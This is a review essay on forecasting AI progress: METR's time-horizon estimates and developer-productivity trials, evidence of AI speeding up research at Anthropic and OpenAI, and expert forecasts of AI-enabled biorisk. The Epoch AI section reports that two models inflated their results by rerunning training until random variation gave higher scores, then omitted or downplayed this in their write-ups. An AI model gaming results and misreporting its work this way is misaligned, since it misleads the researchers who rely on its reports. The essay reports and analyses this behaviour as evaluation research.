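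If METR's figure is ten times too long, the true horizon is 2.7 hours and it takes another 3.3 doublings to reach a given horizon, which adds about 12 months at the faster rate or 23 months at the slower one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Assumption | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
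|---|---|---|
| 27 hours is correct | 9 months | 18 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 17 months | 32 months |
| Human times ten times too long | 21 months | 42 months |
| Both changes | 29 months | 56 months |

These dates run from late summer 2027 to mid-2031, counting from November 2026. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the same milestone between late 2028 and early 2031, but noted that the faster trend since 2024 would bring it forward to about 2027 or early 2028.

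Errors in the level of the time horizon matter more now than when Kwa and colleagues worked through an example with OpenAI's o1. That model's 39-minute horizon was eight doublings short of the target, so another 3.3 doublings would have lengthened the wait by about two-fifths. Adding 3.3 doublings today would more than double the wait. The reply that only the slope matters was a good answer to Witkin in 2025, but it is weaker now because fewer doublings remain.

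The calculation converts each disagreement about the doubling time, the human timings or the required success rate into a difference in months between forecast dates. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about the timings differ by only a year or two about the date. If one expects the milestone in 2027 and the other in 2045, the timings cannot be the reason, and the second person must believe that the trend will slow sharply.

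Better timings would also be affordable. Having three people do each of 30 tasks lasting 27 hours would take 2,430 hours of work, slightly less than the total for the human attempts in the 2025 paper. At the rates METR paid then, basic wages would be between $120,000 and $240,000. Failed attempts and specialists' higher pay would increase the cost, but it would probably still be well below the $1.9 million spent on the laboratory trial with novices.

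More timings would not show whether the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on computing power would slow it somewhat and that AI's help with research would speed it up. Both effects lie in the future, and extending the trend in a straight line, as the calculation does, assumes that they cancel out.

It is also unclear what a model with a 167-hour horizon could do at work. In its list of limitations, METR says that a model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gave it regular feedback, or might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's tasks at that time involved no back-and-forth with a person, so the measure does not distinguish between the two. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of AI that can replace a research staff requires a model that can work almost alone, but one that needs regular feedback would be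 enough to change how software companies work.

Even AI's current effect on ordinary work is hard to estimate from a time horizon. To convert a time horizon into a productivity gain, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its output. METR has measured productivity directly, and its first trial found that using early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down.

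## METR's trials of developer productivity

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 and tried to repeat it later in the year with newer tools. In the first, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The second suggested a speedup, but so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR did not trust the figures. Both people who expect rapid AI progress and people who doubt it have cited these results.

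### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed AI on 136 of the 246 tasks and banned generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none.

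When AI was available, most developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers recorded how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered to pay them for accurate predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| 16 developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
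| 16 developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured figure accounts for how hard the developers expected the tasks to be. Without that adjustment, the gap was 34%, because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been very small.

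The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longer. Their predicted times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, both before and after doing the work.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why they kept using it even though it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the reduced effort contributed to the slowdown.

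### Long timelines, expert users and self-reports

Some readers took the result as evidence against short timelines. A commenter in the online discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* argued that scenarios like *AI 2027* would not lead anyone to expect a slowdown, and that people should take more seriously the possibility that language models are less useful than they seem. Becker and colleagues partly agreed, writing that the slowdown was some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice.

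But the trial measured how useful AI was at one time, whereas most forecasts of short timelines depend on how fast it is improving. Someone could accept the slowdown and still expect it to disappear within a year. The result does suggest that AI is less useful at work than its time horizon implies, but at the current pace of improvement, even a tenfold overestimate would delay a forecast by only about a year.

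Others treated the slowdown as a fact about expert users and the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it when it did not help
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complex
- the AI's output was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project

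These conditions are unusual because most programmers have not spent five years on the same code. Becker and colleagues said their results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Learning to use the tool well could still take hundreds of hours. Becker and colleagues also warned that they had too little data to draw firm conclusions about subgroups.

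The trial is most convincing as a warning against relying on self-reports. The developers' estimate after the study was 39 percentage points from the measured result, even though they were describing work they had just done. However, researchers can't correct other surveys of AI users by subtracting 39 points, because that would assume that programmers with other tools and projects misjudge their productivity by the same amount.

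### How the slowdown fits with growing time horizons

When METR ran the first trial, it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. Many of the trial's tasks were about that long, so it was surprising that the model did not help. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, argued that understanding both results requires looking at what counts as success in each. A program marks the work on METR's time horizon tasks, but the maintainers of a large project also want documentation, tests and readable code.

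METR (2025) tested this explanation on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, wrote code that passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so this was roughly the success rate expected of a model with a one-hour time horizon. METR staff then examined 15 of the attempts by hand, and none could be merged (added to the project) without further work. Even the four that had passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

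This supports Becker's explanation. The model produced working code about as often as its time horizon implied, but working code was only part of the job. The evidence is limited, though, because METR reviewed few attempts, used a simple set-up for the model, and chose projects with unusually strict standards.

Poor finishing cannot fully explain the slowdown either. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these attempts acceptable. The original developers had taken 78 minutes to do the whole task, so repairing the AI's version should still have saved nearly half the time. The slowdown must also have come from other work, such as writing instructions, checking the output and discarding attempts not worth repairing.

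A simple calculation shows how these costs could outweigh the benefit. If a developer does a task by hand whenever the AI fails, then on average:

time with AI = time to instruct and check + chance of failure × time by hand

Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and the AI produces something usable 20% of the time. If instructing it and checking its work takes 47 minutes, and the person does the task by hand whenever it fails, the average task takes 143 minutes, 19% longer than without AI. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time and nothing else changes, the average falls to 95 minutes, 21% less than without AI. A model can therefore improve steadily while still slowing people down, then quite suddenly start to save them time.

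The developers in the trial already knew the code they worked on, so they were also a tougher baseline for AI than the contractors whose times METR used to set its task lengths.

Newer models still often pass tests without producing acceptable work. METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 study of recent AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests.

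### The second trial

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task. METR recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and the reasons for distrusting them.

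| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The direction of these results is easy to misread. METR (2026) reported "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. For the original developers, the estimate had moved by 37 percentage points in AI's favour since the first trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, states that the second trial left this estimate "essentially unchanged". The review seems to have read −18% as an 18% slowdown.

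Both new intervals include zero effect, so neither group's result on its own shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is better supported. If the first trial's estimate and the one for returning developers are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. This calculation is rough because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and the others might have had different results.

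### Why METR distrusted the data

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to give it up for about half their tasks, and a growing share of developers refused to take part. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the least likely to be in the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse, although METR thought developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

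Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Withholding a few tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds two of the four, the remaining eight tasks go from 16 hours to 13, and the saving appears to be only 19%. If the developer withholds all four, AI appears to save nothing.

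Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends 40 minutes of it on another task, recording the full hour makes AI look much slower than it was.

METR concluded that the data were an unreliable measure of AI's current effect, and that the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates. It noted that the missing developers and tasks seemed to be a minority, which limits the error. The conclusion that the true speedup was larger also assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. In the first trial they badly misjudged the average effect, though they could still have been right about which tasks benefited most. If they could not tell, their leaving tasks out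 would have had little effect on the estimate.

It is less clear which way some smaller problems skewed the results. For example, some developers said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. Finishing a task faster is not much of a gain if the code is worse, and the extra time on a slower task may be worthwhile if it produces better tests.

### How each camp read the update

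METR described the results with different degrees of confidence. In the February update, it called its data "very weak evidence" about how much the speedup had grown. In a progress report covering the same months, it wrote that the data suggested newer models "cause material acceleration". These statements are compatible, since the first is about the size of the gain and the second is mainly about whether there was one, but a reader could quote either one alone.

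*An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blog post sympathetic to AI tools, emphasised that so much had changed that METR needed new methods. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) objected to posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, noting that METR considered the data too compromised to support that claim. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, still featured the 2025 slowdown prominently and noted that the later estimates could not reliably establish current gains.

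The refusals show that developers strongly prefer working with AI, but they are weaker evidence of a speedup than the optimists suggest. Developers in the first trial also chose to use AI while it was slowing them down. The sceptics, however, cannot use METR's doubts about the second trial as evidence that AI still slows people down. The estimates and the most serious biases METR identified both point towards a speedup, so AI was more likely than not speeding these developers up by late 2025, though by how much is unknown.

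### METR's other measurements in 2026

METR proposed several ways to fix the experiment, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials that give everyone the same tasks. The Spanish version of METR's research list, *Investigación*, contained no third developer trial as of September 2026. METR has instead tried cheaper methods that do not require anyone to give up AI.

One method uses records of people's work with AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January. Another AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. By this estimate, AI made the work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. The person with the largest speedup usually had more than two agents running at once, so METR's trials, which measured one task at a time, may have missed part of the benefit.

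METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The AI model usually estimated longer times than people did, and the transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with Claude Code. Some of that work was not very valuable. Without AI, one person would have skipped nearly half of it, measured by the estimated time to do it by hand.

In May, METR (2026) explained why such choices make productivity hard to define. Suppose an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The engineer's old workload would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 67%. But the engineer spends the freed time on more code, and so produces four documents and four code changes a day, which would have taken 24 hours before. Measured on this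 new workload, the gain is 200%. Under the formula METR used to value the work, the gain in value is 124%.

Someone who says AI has tripled their speed may therefore be right about the tasks they do now and still produce much less than three times the value. This can explain part of the gap in 2026 between what people report and what trials measure, but not the gap in the first trial, because METR fixed the tasks before developers knew whether they could use AI.

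METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Respondents thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results concern different people and measures, so they don't strictly conflict, but the trial is a reason to doubt the respondents' memory.

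METR had other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers claiming a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Gains for individual programmers may also fail to reach their employer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that the tools made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that times individual tasks would miss much of this extra work, because reviewers do it.

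Forecasts of faster AI progress depend on what happens inside a few AI companies, whose staff, tools and projects differ from those in METR's trials. Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge to infer that AI agents had more than doubled its researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

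## How far AI is speeding up research at its developers

If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models can help its developer build the next one sooner. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI has sped up this research, because companies keep much of their research and some of their best models private. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR then examined the company's internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

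METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

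### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger uncertainty comes from the scale itself, because capability has no natural unit. When a new model solves ten more problems than the last one, the size of the advance depends on how much harder those ten are than the rest. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

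METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It said this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Conclusions about whether the pace has changed depend heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks that reading fails once internal models are included. METR also found a lasting change more plausible because of the internal models, but warned that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger than it was.

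Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This judgement also relied on evidence which Anthropic did not let METR publish.

### Why METR credited AI

More staff, more computing power or better training methods could also explain a faster pace. METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty.

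The interviews offer some support. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

Better training methods are a serious rival explanation. Epoch AI found in April that three of four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and attributed it to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. But these models first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes some of their effect. They explain further acceleration after October 2025 only if developers also got better at training them.

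### Anthropic's August report

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report stated that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged. The report kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, judged that Anthropic was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

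METR reviewed both the public report and a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

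METR has the stronger argument about the wording. A company whose best estimate is just under a factor of two might reasonably see a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" makes the question sound settled.

The gap between METR's and Anthropic's estimates is smaller than it looks, because the two may use different baselines. For its headline figure, METR compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period. Benzinga describes Anthropic as comparing its research with how fast the same work would go without AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates. Without AI's added help, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so that help has multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's central figures and still say that AI's added help has less than doubled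 the pace.

This was the second round of the dispute. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey and argued that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. In an amendment on November 10, five days after METR's assessment, it stated that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

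The policy applies whether Anthropic has observed the acceleration or only expects it, but the basis it gives affects what readers can infer. If Anthropic had said it had observed the acceleration, it would have confirmed that its present models had crossed the threshold and raised the question of when. If they crossed it in July, as METR thinks plausible, the August report missed it. By relying on expectations, Anthropic could accept the policy's consequences without conceding either point. METR's Ajeya Cotra had gone further, judging from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

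Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Opus 4, when it applied stricter safeguards without determining that the model was dangerous. There is a good case for doing so again, since a company that waits for proof of rapid acceleration has less time to respond. But the filing doesn't show whether AI has already doubled the pace of research.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could say where Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder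 to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that progress has roughly doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. METR's conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises the reader's estimate to 60%. Someone who saw the evidence itself might end up much higher or lower, but the reader cannot tell which.

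METR's conclusion is more credible because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The company's incentives are also mixed, because rapid progress attracts investors but invites regulation. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR did this work as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown during the same period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI.

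People also changed their views by different amounts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so an estimate of 2 times greatly surprised him. Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly because he had expected something like it.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Forecasts of very rapid AI development assume that AI makes individual tasks faster, that faster tasks make research projects faster, and that faster projects make models improve faster. Much of the evidence concerns only the first step, and the speedup can shrink at each step.

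| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times as fast | people's opinion of their own work |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 times as much | one product of the work |
| METR's fixed-task pilot | 1.8 times as fast | one task, with a newer model or an older one |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times as fast | progress on benchmarks |

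The polls were informal votes with emoji on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Its first trial with open-source developers had shown how badly people can misjudge such gains. But even if the figure of 12 were right for some kinds of work, it would be compatible with a much smaller gain overall. If AI makes a share f of the original work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

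overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI makes tasks that take up 55% of the time 12 times faster, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if those tasks became instantaneous, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would still take as long as before. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each, which could help researchers find the parts that remain slow.

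METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives better evidence about a single task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Nobody had to work without AI, a requirement that had spoiled METR's second developer trial. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a large gain from one newer model, though the task had an unusually clear goal.

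An increase in code is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa inferred from this that researchers' output had more than doubled, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In a comment on Kwa's note, one reader questioned this assumption by supposing that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise means that extra code can substitute for other work or that much of it is worth less. Another reader gave an example of the second possibility, saying they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

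Speeding up research work does not speed up progress by the same factor either, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. If AI quadruples the effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress only doubles. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought identified two such obstacles: a limited supply of computing power for experiments, and training runs that take months. It thought more efficient algorithms could get round both, since they let researchers run more experiments on the same chips and train each model in less time.

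According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this claim, which matters most for predicting what happens next.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), two weeks after METR. The company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. October success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

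People who expect rapid acceleration can point out that the success rate doubled in seven months. Sceptics can answer that agents still failed at most of these tasks, which are short by research standards. The curve METR uses would predict about 90% success on a three-hour task for a model with the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report, if the curve's slope β is 1. Real work at OpenAI is evidently harder for agents than METR's tasks, or less clearly described.

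The difference in agents' success rates between kinds of work supports the sceptics' point about bottlenecks. If a project needed one task of each of those two kinds, and success on one did not affect the other, agents would finish both unaided about 20% of the time, and a person would have to step in the other 80%. Agents can still save a lot of time in those cases, but how fast the project moves depends on how quickly that person can deal with the failures.

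The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret, because The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that these are delegated tasks. As with the internal data that Naam used, staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise would understate the agents' progress if staff began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they stopped delegating tasks that agents do badly.

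OpenAI's researchers clearly value AI's help. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000 worth. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project, including coming up with the idea (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and was told to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

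On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye credited it with 15% after adjusting for the fact that its method slowed training and excluding improvements from outside the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement.

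Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

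Newer models did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, apparently because it had memorized part of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several poor results. Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

The test is demanding because it compares two models' attempts with one human project that had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same task and chips would also have failed. The test also covers only one invention. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome in two other cases. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

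These failures are good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers, but only weak evidence against METR's estimate. METR mostly described AI helping people, who can supply the ideas and discard the bad results. An assistant that sets up experiments in an afternoon could greatly speed up a laboratory without inventing a training method. The failures matter more for predicting how far the acceleration can go. If people must keep choosing the experiments and checking the results, their time will limit it, however fast the rest of the work becomes. Anthropic's staff told METR of early signs that AI was working more autonomously in some parts of model training, and Epoch AI plans to repeat its test as models improve.

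## Forecasts stated before the result

Most of the disagreements described so far began after someone published a result. A sceptic can decide a test was too easy once a model passes it, and a worried reader can decide a trial was too small once it finds no effect. Either may be right, but nobody can check how the same person would have reacted to the opposite result.

A conditional forecast makes such a check possible. The forecaster says in advance what probability they would give an event if a particular result occurred. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores expert predictions, gathered conditional forecasts in two studies of AI and biology.

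### What a conditional forecast commits someone to

Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk of a certain kind of epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if an AI model passes a named test. The forecaster has agreed in advance to raise the estimate fivefold if a model passes.

The two figures also limit what else the forecaster can consistently believe. With H for the epidemic and E for the pass, the overall risk is an average over the two cases:

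P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% after a pass cannot give a pass more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they give it a 10% chance, their risk estimate after a failure must be about 0.17%. If a pass would raise someone's estimate, a failure must lower it at least slightly.

These figures don't show why a pass would be worrying. The ability might help attackers directly, or an early pass might be a sign that AI is advancing faster in general. Only the first reason supports restricting that particular ability.

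A forecast can be scored only if a stranger could tell whether the result occurred. It must name the test, the pass mark and the deadline, and give a numerical probability instead of a word like "likely". It must define any harm it predicts just as exactly.

Even a well-defined forecast of a rare disaster is nearly impossible to score. If one person gives an epidemic in 2028 a 0.3% chance and another gives it 1.5%, a year without one barely favours the lower figure. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour that figure by ten to one. Forecasts of test scores and trial results are much more useful for comparing forecasters, because the answers arrive within months or a few years.

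### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists whose past predictions of world events have scored well for accuracy. Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 capabilities that AI might have.

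The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if, in early 2026, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

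Most respondents did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

A person can misjudge when a model will pass a test and still be right about what a pass means, so being wrong about the date does not make the 1.5% wrong. But a surprise this large is also evidence, and could mean that AI was advancing faster than the experts thought, which would justify more worry, or that the test was easier than they thought, which would justify less.

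The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help in a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept the most capable models' weights private and protected those models against jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's refusals), and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

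This scenario oddly received a lower figure than the virology test, even though a world where half of non-experts can make influenza virus is much closer to an epidemic than one where a model scores well on a written test. With 46 experts, chance could explain the small reversal. People may also find it hard to distinguish between probabilities this close to 1%. Either way, the direction of the shifts is more reliable than their exact size.

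### Predictions for the laboratory trial

The institute's next study was about Active Site's trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 people predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and models |
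|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated the novices, and the virologists did so by the most. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they had overestimated the novices by even more than the median forecaster did. They cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects that social science experiments will find.

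These predictions are valuable partly because they record a disagreement that had nothing to do with AI. Virologists predicted that nearly four times as many novices would succeed with only the internet as superforecasters predicted. After 6.6% of that group succeeded in the trial, survey respondents could claim to have expected the result only if they had said so beforehand. In reflections published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who worked on both the trial and the epidemic study, called predictions registered in advance a very useful reference point for interpreting the trial.

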